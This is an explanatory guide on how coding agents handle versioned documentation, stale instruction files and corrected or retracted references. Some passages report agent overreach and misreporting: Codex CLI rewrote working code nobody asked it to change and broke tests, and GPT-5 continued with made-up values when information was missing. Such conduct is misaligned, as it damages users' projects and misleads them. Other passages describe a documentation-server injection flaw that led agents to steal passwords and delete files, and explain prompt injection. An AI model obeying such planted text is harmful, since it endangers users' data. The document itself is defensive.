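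The agent has to include the version in the library identifier when it requests documentation. Otherwise, the documentation server returns pages for the latest release it has indexed, as Context7's *Versioned Library Documentation for AI Coding Tools* explains. Those pages are often wrong for a project on an older release. A coding agent can normally get the version from the project's `package.json`, but it has to open the file and add the version to its request. The guide, however, says that an agent can't see this file.

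Context7 recommends requesting documentation by major version, so an agent working on a project with Next.js 15.1.2 would request version 15. This is too coarse for some changes. For example, PyTorch added the `bias` parameter between 2.0 and 2.1, and a request for "version 2" doesn't distinguish those releases. The server also accepts full version numbers, which are safer when the index has them, though coverage of older releases can be sparse. Context7's instructions conflict on the request format. The guide puts the version after an @ sign, while the copy on Mintlify puts it after a slash. Both forms may work.

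Several parties decide what the server holds. According to Context7's *Adding Libraries*, anyone can submit a public repository, and the service refreshes popular libraries more often. Little-used libraries, for which models most need documentation, may therefore have the oldest entries. A library's maintainers can claim its entry, choose which folders and versions it includes, and add recommendations that agents receive with the documentation.

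According to Context7's *Library Owners*, the server skips changelogs and any folder whose name contains a word such as "deprecated", "legacy" or "outdated", unless the maintainers set their own exclusions. This keeps old advice out of answers about the current release. It also removes the files most likely to record what changed, and perhaps the only pages that suit a project on an old version. Context7 now offers experimental tools for upgrade guides and source code search, which may supply some of the missing information.

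An AI agent, rather than the library's maintainers, writes some of what the server returns. Upstash's *How Context7 Researches Its Own Weak Spots* (2026) reports that about 17% of the code snippets it serves come from the agent's answers. When the documentation answers a question badly, the agent studies the library's code and writes a better answer, which the server stores for similar questions. Each answer has an expiry date, after which the agent rewrites it from the current code. That protects users of the latest release, but Upstash doesn't explain whether the answers are tied to a version, so they may mislead someone on an older one.

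Outsiders can't easily check any of this because Upstash keeps the indexing code private. Upstash states in *Context7 Platform*, the description published with the server's code, that it doesn't guarantee the documentation is accurate, complete or secure.

Open submission also creates a security problem. Upstash's *Inside Context7's Quality Stack* (2025) describes how someone could copy the Next.js repository, add a few code examples and appear in the results with the same quality score as the original. Upstash responded with the reputation rating, which depends partly on the age and follower count of the organisation that owns the repository.

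More seriously, Context7 delivered maintainers' recommendations to agents exactly as submitted, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks*. NVD's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, records that in versions up to 2.1.2 an attacker could use these recommendations to steal passwords and delete files when an agent made a routine request for documentation. An agent should therefore treat text from a documentation server as information about a library, never as instructions to carry out.

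### Changelogs and code examples

When an agent can't find documentation for the installed version, it can check the changelog, the maintainers' list of what they changed in each release. Looking only for a section on deprecated functions isn't enough. *Evolution of Deprecated APIs and Their Replacements in Python Libraries* (He and Xiao, 2026) sampled five releases from each of 33 Python libraries and found such a section in only 38 of the 165 changelogs. Some of the other 127 may have lacked one because the release deprecated nothing.

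The notice is often elsewhere in the list and worded differently. The most common word stem in the relevant entries was "deprecat", with 211 uses, but "mov" appeared 156 times and "instead" 96 times. A set of 15 such stems matched over 99% of the entries. An agent that searches a changelog only for "deprecated" would miss some entries that announce a move or a replacement.

Changelogs also don't always give advance warning. He and Xiao traced 830 deprecated classes, functions and methods for which maintainers had named a replacement. In 68.6% of cases, the old call still worked in the release that announced the change. In the rest, it had stopped working by the time the changelog first named both it and its replacement. The changelog for the version a project currently uses can't warn an agent about those cases, so the agent has to read the entries for the version it is upgrading to.

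Code examples are harder to match to a version, because a snippet from a forum or another project usually has no version label. Search tools also barely favour current code. *CoQuIR* (Geng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 retrieval systems on descriptions of Python functions. For each description, the systems ranked two nearly identical pieces of code, one using a deprecated function and the other its recommended replacement. The best system, Voyage-code-3, put the recommended code first 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice. The OpenAI embedding model used in the VersionRAG tests did so 52% of the time.

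BM25, a traditional keyword-matching method, scored only 18%, probably because of ties rather than a tendency to rank deprecated code higher. The descriptions left out the functions' names, so the two pieces of code could easily get the same keyword score, and the measure counts a tie as a failure.

Telling the search systems to prefer better code made little difference, but training them on pairs of good and bad code raised their scores by 20% to 30% on the qualities Geng and colleagues measured, which also included correctness and security. Code-writing models that used the retrained search produced fewer deprecated calls.

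Preferring current code suits an up-to-date project. In a project on an older release, the recommended replacement for a deprecated function may not exist yet, so the deprecated function may be the right one to use. Before copying an example with no version label, an agent should check that the installed package contains every function and parameter the example uses.

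## When documentation and code disagree, which should an agent follow?

An agent should rely on the code for how a project works now and on the documentation for what the software is meant to do. Instruction files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md describe both, and many are partly out of date. *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) found possible stale references in the instruction files of 82 of 356 public repositories (23.0%).

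The researchers checked instruction files with an existing tool for READMEs and wikis. It extracts the names of functions, files and other code elements from an instruction file and searches for them in two snapshots of the code, one from when the file first appeared and one from the present. A name counts as stale if only the older snapshot contains it. Of 18,048 names found in the older snapshots, 230 had since disappeared. Rolldown's AGENTS.md file gave a path to a file that no longer existed, and an instruction file in a Microsoft project named a library that the project had dropped.

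The 23.0% is a rough figure, and the true share could be higher or lower. One of the researchers examined 50 of the flagged names and judged 32 to be stale, 12 to be false alarms and 6 to be unclear. But the checker misses names that someone added to the file later, and it can't detect outdated conventions or descriptions of the architecture.

Large, active projects have the same problem. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) describe how the database company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of the React library, but for another 13 days a file for agents still listed version 18 and included an instruction to skip React 19 patterns. The maintainers of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, deleted a document from its repository, but for another 24 days an AGENTS.md file there still contained an instruction for agents to keep that document up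 to date.

### Agents usually follow the file

To find out what agents do in this situation, Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects. Each had three to eight working modules, a set of passing tests, an instruction file and a request for a new feature. Adding the feature involved four or five choices between a pair of conventions, such as printing messages or sending them through Python's `logging` library. The existing code always used one convention and the instruction file asked for the other. Across the projects, the two conventions in each of the 16 pairs swapped places between code and instruction file, so a model's own habits couldn't favour either source.

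Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol worked on every project twice with the ordinary setup and twice with one added sentence, for a total of 320 runs. The agents worked unattended and received only the feature request as a prompt.

In the ordinary set-up, 649 of 720 choices (90.1%) followed the instruction file, 4.2% followed the code, and the rest matched neither. Claude Code followed the file in 86.4% of its choices and Codex CLI in 93.9%.

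An agent can recognise a conflict and still resolve it the wrong way. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 final replies, yet 86.2% of the choices in those 79 runs followed the file. In one reply it treated the code as the part that was out of line, listing existing modules that "go against CLAUDE.md".

Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only 2 of its 80 replies. In 60 runs it followed AGENTS.md without comment, and in the other 20 it rewrote code to match the file. These rewrites removed a median of 198 lines from nine files, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of the 20 runs. In one project, AGENTS.md specified plain text constants where the code used an enumeration (a fixed set of named values) called `Column`. The agent replaced the enumeration, so the original tests could no longer import it.

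The added sentence instructed the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" wherever documentation and code disagreed, and to point out each inconsistency in its final reply. It went into the user's own instruction file, which the agent loads for every project.

| | Ordinary set-up | With the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the code, both agents | 4.2% | 91.4% |
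| Claude Code | 7.5% | 94.4% |
| Codex CLI | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 20 of 160 | 0 of 160 |
| Runs in which all tests passed | 89.4% | 100% |

All of the improvement in test results came from Codex CLI, because each of its failing runs had been a rewrite. With the sentence, both agents also reported the conflicts they found in all 160 runs.

*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) had already found the same tendency in a different set-up. The researchers put ten engineering rules in a file called STYLE.md and wrote modules that broke either four or all ten. Across 39 trials with two coding agents, the new code followed STYLE.md in every decision where the file and the existing modules disagreed.

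In some trials, the agents followed the document even though it required the worse practice and the existing modules showed the better one, so they weren't following it just because it recommended sensible code. They stored money as floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors, although the existing code used whole cents. In Xu and Wu's study, however, Claude Code followed the file in fewer than half of the choices about money. Neither study explains the difference.

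Mohammadi and colleagues also compared having a bad document with having no document. Across 3,385 decisions, agents wrote the better form 100% of the time when the document agreed with good code, 33% of the time when they had only the good code, and never when the document prescribed the worse form. The researchers conclude that deleting an outdated convention file is better than leaving it in place. But if a team can correct the file, that is better than deleting it, because agents don't reliably copy good examples from the code around them.

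### Does the instruction hierarchy explain it?

Xu and Wu attribute the behaviour to the instruction hierarchy, an order of priority that AI companies train into their models. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, gives the order as system, developer, user and tool. System messages come from the company that provides the model, developer messages come from whoever built the application, and tool messages contain the results of searches and commands and the contents of opened files.

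Guo and colleagues define the order with sets. The model starts with all possible responses and keeps only those that satisfy the highest-ranked role's instructions. It then moves to the next role down. If some of the remaining responses also satisfy that role's instructions, the model keeps only those. If none do, it ignores that role's instructions.

The hierarchy partly protects against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a web page or file to redirect an agent, for example by telling it to forward private emails. A model that ranks tool output last should treat the planted text as information and continue the user's task.

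A model receives a project's instruction file and its code in different ways. Claude Code puts CLAUDE.md in a user message near the start of the session, with a note that the model must follow the instructions exactly. Codex CLI puts AGENTS.md in the same kind of message without that note. The model sees the code only as tool output, when the agent opens a file. Xu and Wu argue that an outdated line in the instruction file therefore has higher priority, as an instruction, than the current code, which is tool output.

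From this they predicted that agents would follow a stale file even after noticing the conflict, and that a sentence giving precedence to the code would reverse the result. Both predictions were right, and the experiment firmly establishes that the sentence works in these projects. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because other explanations lead to the same predictions. Under almost any account of how agents work, we would expect them to obey a sentence telling them how to settle this kind of conflict.

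One simpler explanation is that only the instruction file contains an instruction. Code that uses `logging` shows a convention but doesn't require anyone to follow it. Under Guo and colleagues' definition, such code rules out no responses, so an instruction to use `print` would prevail whatever rank the code had.

The agents may also have thought the file was the newer source. Xu and Wu call it stale, but they don't mention anything in the projects that would have shown an agent which source came first. A team that had just decided to switch from `logging` to `print` would write the same line.

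To separate these explanations, researchers would have to keep the words the same and change how they reach the agent, for example by making the agent open the instruction file with a tool or by pasting the code into the user's message. Xu and Wu didn't do this. The trials by Mohammadi and colleagues come close, and they count against the simplest version of the explanation based on how text reaches the agent. STYLE.md was an ordinary project file, so the agents presumably received its rules as tool output, just like the code, and they still followed the rules every time. But the tasks appear to have told the agents to reread STYLE.md, which may have given it some of the authority of an instruction. Mohammadi and colleagues leave open whether the agents followed the document over the code because of its authority, because it was prose, or because of the order in which they read things.

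The published training methods don't settle the question either, because they use conflicts between two instructions. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes how Wallace and colleagues, who introduced the hierarchy in 2024, trained models to ignore lower-priority requests that conflicted with higher-priority ones. In a typical task from IH-Challenge, a high-ranking message requires an answer in a certain format, and a lower-ranking message is meant to make the model break that format. Xu and Wu's explanation depends on this training carrying over to conflicts between an instruction and a fact about the code.

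That assumption could be tested with the version of GPT-5 mini that Guo and colleagues trained on their dataset. The training raised the model's average score for respecting the hierarchy from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 benchmarks. If the hierarchy is the cause, the trained version should follow stale instruction files more often than the original. Neither team reports this comparison.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, doesn't require them to follow instructions they suspect are mistaken, such as those in outdated documentation. It gives tool output no authority by default, but makes an exception for coding, where it assumes that a user who asks for a feature wants the agent to act on AGENTS and README files and relevant code comments. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully match the policy. An agent can check an instruction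 against the code and still guard against planted text, because it can treat code as evidence without obeying commands written in it.

### Stale paths and commands

Conventions are a hard case because a project can work with either one. A folder path is easier because the folder either exists or doesn't. The three stale lines that Mehtiyev and colleagues took from real projects were of the easier kind. Besides the test command in pyflow, they used a line from the cog project that named the file containing an interface, and a procedure from the aghub project that told agents to put new code in a particular folder. The maintainers had since moved all three locations.

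Agents used the old location in nearly all the pyflow runs, in 55 of 80 aghub runs and in none of the 84 cog runs. This depended largely on whether the task led the agent to what the line described. Every repair in pyflow ended with running the tests, whereas no task in cog required the moved file.

In aghub, how often agents went to the old folder depended on how specific the bug report was. When it mentioned only a general area of the program, they went there in 39 of 40 runs. When it named the faulty function and gave its current location, Haiku still went there in 4 of 20 runs and Sonnet in 12 of 20. The bug report and the instruction file both reached the model in user messages, so a difference in rank between user messages and tool output can't explain why Sonnet followed the outdated instruction file.

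The agents fixed the bug in 724 of the 732 runs, and the success rate was almost the same whether the line was stale, corrected or missing. In half of the pyflow tasks, all 15 of Sonnet's runs produced identical repairs, so a reviewer who saw only the finished code couldn't have detected the stale line. But the stale command made Sonnet's process worse. Sonnet averaged 7.8 tool calls on the pyflow tasks with the stale command and 5.8 with the corrected one, and in nearly half of its runs with the stale command, its first check of the repair ran no tests.

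Sonnet averaged 7.8 tool calls per run whether the stale command was left in or deleted, compared with 5.8 when the command was correct. Deleting it didn't help because Sonnet then had to figure out how to run the tests. In aghub, agents still went to the old folder in 20 of 80 runs after the researchers deleted the line, because they guessed the location from the structure of the code. With the corrected line, no agent used an old location in any project. A stale line is therefore worth correcting, but a team can't count on agents to do it unasked.

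Software can catch many of these errors without deciding whether the file or the code is right. Mehtiyev and colleagues suggest that the program that loads an instruction file should flag paths that don't exist, and that an agent should treat a test run with no tests as a failure. They also recommend `pipefail`, a shell setting that reports an error if any command in a pipe fails, which would have exposed many of the failed test commands in pyflow. They didn't test these measures.

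### Why the code shouldn't always win

Xu and Wu's sentence gives the code precedence in every disagreement. They tested it only in projects where the instruction file was the outdated source, so following the code was always right. The 91.4% result shows that agents obey the sentence, but not that obeying it would be right in other projects. The perfect test results have the same limitation, because the existing code passed its own tests from the start.

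Suppose a team decides to replace `print` with `logging` and updates CLAUDE.md before changing the code. If agents were told to follow the code when it conflicts with the documentation, they would keep adding `print` calls, and every new feature would add to the work of switching over.

The risk is greater when the documentation states what the software must do. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (Arman and Molybog, 2026) constructs an example involving access control. The program's `is_allowed` function checked a list of allow and deny rules in order and returned the first match. Only the documentation revealed that rules with higher priority came first and that, at equal priority, a denial overrode a permission.

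If a permission and a denial have equal priority and the permission is listed first, the code lets the person in, but the documentation requires the program to keep them out. An agent that copies the code's behaviour into a new function would reproduce a security hole.

Arman and Molybog asked a small Gemini model to add a function that applied the intended order. It failed all three attempts with the code alone and succeeded in all three with the documentation. They got the same result in two other small programs whose documentation stated a requirement that the code didn't show. In a further test of the access-control task, they used documentation generated by OpenWiki, an AI tool that describes existing code. This documentation correctly described the program as going through the rules in order and ignoring priority. The model failed all four attempts with it, as it did with no documentation,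 but passed all four with the researchers' own text.

These tests were small, and the researchers checked the model against requirements they had written themselves. The tests show that code alone can't supply this kind of information, but they don't measure how often real documentation does. They also show that an agent can't use documentation generated from code as an independent check on that code, because such documentation will describe a bug as normal behaviour.

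In ordinary bug fixing, the same study found no benefit from documentation when the agent could read the code. On 58 tasks from a public benchmark, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 33 with only the bug report and 29 with an added summary of the relevant file, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The summaries mostly repeated what the code already showed. The documentation that did help contained information missing from the code, which an agent would disregard if it always favoured the code.

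### Rules, descriptions and contracts

Xu and Wu distinguish between rules for the agent and descriptions of the code, and recommend training models to check the descriptions. The access-control example fits neither category, so we need a third for statements of what the software must do.

- *A rule* tells people and agents how to work on the project, for example "Run the tests before you commit". The code can't make it false. If existing code breaks a rule about how to write code, an agent should follow the rule in new code and leave the old code alone unless the user asks for a change.
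- *A description* states how the project is now, for example that the tests are in a certain folder. The code can prove it wrong, and the agent should then follow the code.
- *A contract* states what the software must do for the people or programs that rely on it, for example that a denial overrides a permission. If the code does something else, either the code has a bug or the contract is out of date. Reading the code can't show which, so the agent should neither copy the behaviour into new code nor rewrite the documentation to match it.

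An agent can classify a line of documentation by asking whether a mismatch with the code would mean that someone had broken a rule, that a description was out of date, or that the software might not be doing what it should.

The wording of a line is a poor guide to whether it is a rule or a description. "Use print() for progress messages" is phrased as a command, but Xu and Wu treat such lines as records of how the code looked when someone wrote them. A team could equally mean it as a rule for all new code. A line can also be both. The test command in pyflow combined a rule to run the tests with a description of where they were. When the tests moved, only the location became wrong, so the right response was to find the tests and run them, as nearly all the agents eventually did.

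When a line could be either a rule or a description, the project's history may show which. If someone wrote the line before the team changed the convention throughout the code, it is probably a stale description. If the line is newer than the code, it may be a rule that the team hasn't finished applying. The agent needs the line's date because the file's date can be misleading. In cog, the stale line remained through 13 later edits to its file.

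Under a more careful version of Xu and Wu's sentence, an agent would follow the code on locations, commands and established conventions, follow the documentation on required behaviour, and leave existing code alone unless the task calls for changing it. This version is untested, and it depends on the agent being able to tell the categories apart.

### When to ask the user

Asking about every mismatch would make an agent tiresome to use. The Model Spec advises models to follow instructions in files when they are clearly intended and carry little risk, and to ask when following them could have serious side effects. In other cases, it tells models to make a best guess and state the assumption prominently in the final answer.

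A choice between `print` and `logging` rarely justifies a question. Unless the history points to a new rule, the agent can match the existing code and mention the conflict in its final message. An agent should ask in these cases:

- The task depends on behaviour for which the contract and the code disagree, especially if it affects access, money or stored data.
- Following the documentation would mean rewriting working code that the user didn't ask the agent to change, as Codex CLI did in 20 runs.
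- The history suggests that the team is partway through a change, so both the old and the new convention have some support.

The agent should quote both sources in its question and explain what depends on the answer. In the access-control example, it could say that the documentation gives priority to denials, that `is_allowed` returns the first match, and that the new function will admit or exclude some people depending on which is right.

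An agent that works unattended can't wait for a reply. It should leave existing code as it is, choose the option that is easiest to reverse, and report the conflict. If neither option is safe, as with access to private data, it should leave the affected part undone and finish the rest of the task.

Whether an agent will stop at all depends heavily on the model. Mohammadi and colleagues tested this by removing every fact a task required. Claude Opus reported that it was blocked in all eight trials and Claude Sonnet in two of eight, while GPT-5 in Codex CLI carried on with made-up values in all eight. An agent facing a conflict may find it even easier to carry on, because it has two answers instead of none. A team that wants an agent to stop over a particular kind of conflict should therefore say so in the instruction file and state which source takes precedence.

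## How can an agent learn that a reference has been corrected or withdrawn?

An agent usually has to look for corrections itself, because publishers tend to issue them separately and leave the original text online, often with no sign that it has been corrected. In a software project, the agent can check the documentation against the code, but it has nothing similar for a standard, a law or a paper.

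*Interoperation Between DHCP and BOOTP* (Droms, 1993) explains how servers should handle both DHCP, the system still used to give computers their network addresses, and its predecessor, BOOTP. The document is RFC 1534, part of the numbered series that contains most internet standards. It tells servers to identify which kind of client sent a message by looking for an option called "DHCP message type", and gives this option's number as 51.

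RFC 1534 gives the wrong number, 51, for the DHCP message type option. In IANA's official register, *Dynamic Host Configuration Protocol (DHCP) and Bootstrap Protocol (BOOTP) Parameters*, the message type is option 53, and option 51 is the length of time a device may keep its address. Every DHCP message includes option 53, but a client can leave out option 51, so a server that looked for 51 would mistake some DHCP clients for BOOTP clients. Under the other rules in RFC 1534, it would then ignore those clients or, if it assigns addresses to BOOTP clients automatically, give them addresses that never expire.

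A reader reported the mistake in RFC 1534 in September 2001, and the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2001) lists the correction as verified. The RFC's text still has the wrong number, 51. One official web page for the document has a link labelled "Errata", but an agent that downloads the plain text doesn't get that link.

Checking a second standard could reinforce the error. RFC 2939, published seven years after RFC 1534, contains the same wrong number, and the RFC Editor lists a correction for it too. An agent that compared the two would find that they agree and might stop checking.

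### How publishers issue corrections

RFCs don't change after publication, and the text, PDF and XML versions never include errata, according to the RFC Editor's *Errata in RFCs*. Anyone can report an erratum, and the report appears online as soon as they submit it, as Russo and Mahoney (2026), in *Current Process for Handling RFC Errata Reports*, explain. An agent therefore has to read the status of each report:

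- *Reported*: nobody has confirmed the error yet.
- *Verified*: reviewers have accepted the correction.
- *Held for Document Update*: the change should wait for a new version of the standard. This covers matters of style, but also clear technical errors with no agreed solution.
- *Rejected*: the report is wrong or redundant, or it proposes too large a change for an erratum.

A rejected erratum report can mislead an agent, because reviewers can reject a report without finding that the original text is right. Under the rules of the IESG (2021), the committee that oversees these standards, a significant change belongs in a new RFC, not in an erratum. The report's notes explain why it was rejected.

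In EU law, a correction is called a corrigendum, which Biel and Pytel (2020) define as an instrument in the Official Journal that formally corrects an error in one or more language versions of an act. A corrigendum can come more than 20 years after the act. The Council of the EU's *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments* (2026), for example, is a draft corrigendum to the Greek, French, Italian and Finnish texts of a 2003 regulation on genetically modified food. When an error appears in only some language versions, an agent can also find it by comparing the passage across languages.

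EUR-Lex, the EU's legal website, also publishes consolidated versions, which combine an act with its later amendments and corrections. According to its page *Consolidation*, these have no legal effect. An agent can use one to find the current wording, but it should cite the act and the corrigendum for anything that matters legally.

Chip makers usually publish an errata sheet alongside the datasheet, and each entry applies to particular revisions of the chip. Raspberry Pi puts the errata for its RP2350 microcontroller in an appendix to the datasheet. Erratum E9 covers a fault in the input pins. Normally, a program can turn on a pull-down resistor inside the chip so that an unconnected pin reads as 0. On the first revision sold, a small leakage current can hold the pin at about 2.2 volts, so it reads as 1. A stronger resistor outside the chip prevents this, and later revisions fix the fault.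 An agent that retrieved only the passage on pull-down resistors could write code that runs but reads the wrong value.

Journals publish corrections and retractions as separate notices. The publisher normally marks the paper on its own site, but copies in repositories, on personal pages and in saved files stay as they were. On arXiv, a server for preprints (papers posted before a journal has reviewed them), a revised paper gets a new version number and the earlier versions remain available. A link that includes a version number still leads to that version, even if the researchers have since fixed an error or withdrawn the paper.

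### Corrected errors in training data

Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, searched four public datasets used to train language models for passages that an official body had already corrected. A sample of FineWeb, a collection of web pages, still contained the wrong version of the text for 60 of 2,321 verified RFC errata, including the one in RFC 1534. The corrected text also appeared in a page collected after the erratum was reported for only two of the 60.

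The count of 60 is a minimum, because the sample was about 1/150 of the English collection. The count also depends on which date is used for a correction. Gracia counted pages collected more than a month after someone reported the error. Counting from the erratum's last update instead left only two cases, mostly because many errata were updated during a 2019 migration.

The problem was much worse in EurlexResources, a dataset of EU law. Of 2,082 errors that the search could check, 1,989 (95.5%) were still there in their original form, and Gracia found no corrigenda in the dataset. In a random sample of 100, 46 corrections changed the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a rule. For example, the French text of a directive on drivers' working time required employers to keep records for at least one year, and the correction changed this to two years.

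Gracia matched a list of retracted papers against peS2o, a large collection of research papers, and found about 12,200 of them there, roughly a third of the list. In a checked sample, 79% had nothing in the collection to show that they had been retracted.

Retracted findings also reach an agent through papers that have not been retracted. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (Mohasel Arjomandi, 2026) found that 2.1% of 10.5 million biomedical papers from 2015 to 2023 cited work that a journal had already retracted. An agent should therefore trace an important claim to the paper that first reported it and check whether that paper has been corrected or retracted. But it shouldn't dismiss a paper for citing one retracted work, since only 0.27% of such papers were later retracted, compared with 0.035% of those that cited none.

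### What models remember about corrections

Models are a poor guide to whether a text has been corrected. Gracia wrote 59 questions on EU law whose answers differed between the published and corrected versions, and put them to five models without giving them any documents. In 57% of the 295 answers, the model gave neither version. When it gave one, it was the wrong version 45% of the time. Only one answer included an admission that the model didn't know.

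The five models were Mistral 7B, Mistral Small 3.2, Mistral Medium 3.5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B. Their error rates ranged from 37% to 50%, and larger models were not visibly more accurate. With so few questions, the true overall rate could be anywhere from 31% to 60%. Models gave the wrong version in 53% of their decisive answers about corrections to a rule's scope, the most debatable category, and in 32% of their other decisive answers.

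These results don't show that the datasets caused the wrong answers. Gracia compared a model trained on legal texts, including EurlexResources, with the model it was built from. The legal model was expected to favour the wrong passages more often, but it didn't.

*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested models' memory of retractions more directly. The study gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed papers and asked whether each had been retracted. Journals had retracted all of them before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. GPT-OSS 120B recognised 29 of the retractions (18%), Gemma 3 27B recognised 25 and DeepSeek R1 70B recognised 19. Since these papers were well known, models probably do worse on obscure ones.

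Correct answers often came with wrong explanations. Gemma 3 correctly reported that *Nature* had retracted a paper on superconductivity near room temperature, but it gave data fabrication as one reason. According to the journal's notice, the problem was instead that the paper misreported where its materials came from and how the researchers took and processed their measurements. An agent that repeated Gemma's explanation would falsely accuse named scientists of fabricating data.

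Across about 34,000 unretracted papers, the models wrongly reported a retraction only 28 times when given titles and abstracts and 55 times when given full texts. An agent therefore has good reason to look up any retraction a model recalls, but a model's failure to recall one is almost no evidence that the paper hasn't been retracted.

The models often justified a "no" by pointing out that the abstract didn't mention a retraction, which suggests that they were relying on the text they were given and not on memory. Thelwall's comparison set happened to include three retracted papers whose titles began with "RETRACTED:". The models identified these correctly in eight of nine answers when given the full texts.

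### What a label changes

Gracia tested the effect of labels by showing the same five models the published and corrected passages side by side and asking which one applied. Each pair appeared in both orders.

| What the model saw | Chose the corrected version |
|---|---|
| The two passages alone | 53.4% |
| The passages, with the name of the act and the location | 53.4% |
| The same, with each passage labelled as the original or the corrigendum, with its date | 92.9% |

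Without labels, the models performed close to chance. The four larger ones chose whichever passage came second in 82% to 95% of cases, and they chose the same version in both orders for only 44 of 236 pairs. With labels, those four chose the corrected version 99% to 100% of the time, while Mistral 7B, the smallest model, chose it 65% of the time.

An agent can't be expected to spot a correction by reading both texts carefully, because nothing in the wording of the original and corrected versions of a legal deadline or an option number shows which applies. Chauhan (2026) likewise argues in *Dead Science Walking* that a research agent can't discount retracted evidence if the retraction isn't in its input.

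The labelled test was easy, however, because the prompt explained that one version came from a corrigendum and the label identified which one. A real correction may be on a page that the agent never opens, or in a notice that describes a change without repeating the full passage. Gracia didn't test any product that retrieves documents, so the result shows what models do with a label once they have it, not how often they would get one.

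Claude, an AI model, both wrote the questions and judged the answers. The only human check was by a law student, who reviewed some of the examples. Gracia co-founded the company that develops the measurement tool used in the study. These are reasons for caution about the exact rates, but the jump from 53% to nearly 100% is too large for a few misjudged cases to explain.

### Do tools with web access check?

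Tools that can search the web could look up a paper's status, but the available tests suggest that they often don't find it or don't mention it. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025 (*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, 2026). They asked each tool for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and also asked whether the paper had been retracted and why.

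ChatGPT 5 did best, with all five answers correct for 8 of the 15 papers. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are made for researchers, didn't get all five right for any paper. Depending on the tool, the topic overviews included the retracted paper without a warning in 2 to 8 of the 15 cases. When the researchers repeated the questions, about a quarter of Consensus's answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse.

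The scoring was strict, since all five answers had to be correct and vague wording such as "heavily criticised" counted as wrong. The tools tested were also free versions that are now more than a year old. Labenbacher and colleagues couldn't tell whether the tools failed to find the retraction or found it and left it out. They suggest the research tools may have relied on databases that weren't updated often enough.

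Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, took 93 retracted papers on stem cells and asked three chatbots which study had reached each paper's conclusion. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted papers and mentioned the retraction in about 47 of them. Grok 3 used retracted papers in 69 answers and mentioned the retraction in 32. Using a retracted paper was acceptable because the question asked for that study, but leaving out its status was a mistake. DeepSeek-V3 almost never found the right paper and invented references in 82 answers.

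A developer can use ordinary code to check for retractions instead of relying on the model to do it. *MagTrace* (Sun and Peng, 2026) describes an agent, built on Claude Sonnet 5, that searches the literature for the magnetic structure of a material. The model can use a tool to look up whether a journal has retracted a paper, but a program also checks every cited paper before the agent gives its answer. If one has been retracted, the program sends the answer back with a request for a different citation.

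In 108 runs on 18 materials, the final check never found a retracted paper. The design is sound because it doesn't rely on the model to notice a problem, but the experiment can't show how well the check detects retracted papers. It also covers only the papers cited in the answer. A retracted paper could have influenced the agent's reasoning without being cited, so it is safer to check each paper when the agent opens it.

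### The lookup

The agent needs an identifier for the reference, such as an RFC number or a paper's DOI, the permanent code that publishers assign to articles. It can then check the appropriate register:

| Reference | Where to look | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| RFC | The RFC Editor's errata list, and its index for later RFCs | Whether the erratum is verified, and whether a newer RFC updates or replaces this one |
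| EU act | The consolidated version and any corrigenda | The date, and which languages the correction covers |
| Chip datasheet | The maker's errata sheet or the errata appendix | The exact model and revision of the chip |
| Journal paper | Crossref's record for the DOI, including Retraction Watch data | Corrections and expressions of concern as well as retractions |
| Preprint | The latest version on the preprint server | Whether researchers have withdrawn it, and whether a journal version exists |

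Crossref, which registers DOIs for most journals, also distributes the Retraction Watch database, a public list of retractions. Retractions are usually easy to look up. When Gracia checked 397 papers that journals had retracted at least two years earlier, OpenAlex, a free index of research, marked 392 of them as retracted. Even so, 212 of the 397 had been cited at least a year after their retraction. The main problem with older retractions is therefore that people and tools don't check for them, though a recent retraction may take time to reach every index.

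A program can download all RFC errata in a single file, `errata.json`, or fetch an HTML version of an RFC with verified corrections inserted (Russo and Mahoney, March 2026). The errata system moved to a new address in May (IETF, *New RFC Editor website is live*, 2026), so developers should confirm that older lookup tools still work.

The search should run when the agent fetches the reference, and the result should go into the model's input beside the passage it concerns. For RFC 1534, the label could be "Published October 1993. Verified erratum 545: for option 51, read 53." Like a version label on documentation, this shows the model which text applies. A notice at the top of a long document is less useful because the agent may retrieve only a passage from the middle.

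The label also needs to distinguish "no correction found" from "not checked". If the register is unavailable or the agent can't identify the document, the status is unknown. Saved results need a date, because a journal can retract a paper the day after the agent checks it.

A reference can be wrong even when a search finds no correction. The wrong number in RFC 1534 went unreported for almost eight years, so the errata list would not have shown it during that time. Before writing an option number or a voltage into a program, an agent can also check it against a separate primary source, such as the IANA register or a measurement on the chip.

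Registers also leave out findings that later research has overturned, because journals don't normally retract a paper for being superseded. Sun and Peng give the example of the magnetic material Na₂Co₂TeO₆, which has four entries in the main database of magnetic structures. Two give an older structure that Sun and Peng's sources describe as superseded, and one gives the current structure, but the database doesn't mark which is current. Their agent usually reported both structures as disputed, and gave the current one higher confidence in only two of six runs. For questions like this, an agent has to search for newer work on the same subject as well as for notices about the paper it has.

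### When the retraction doesn't affect the fact

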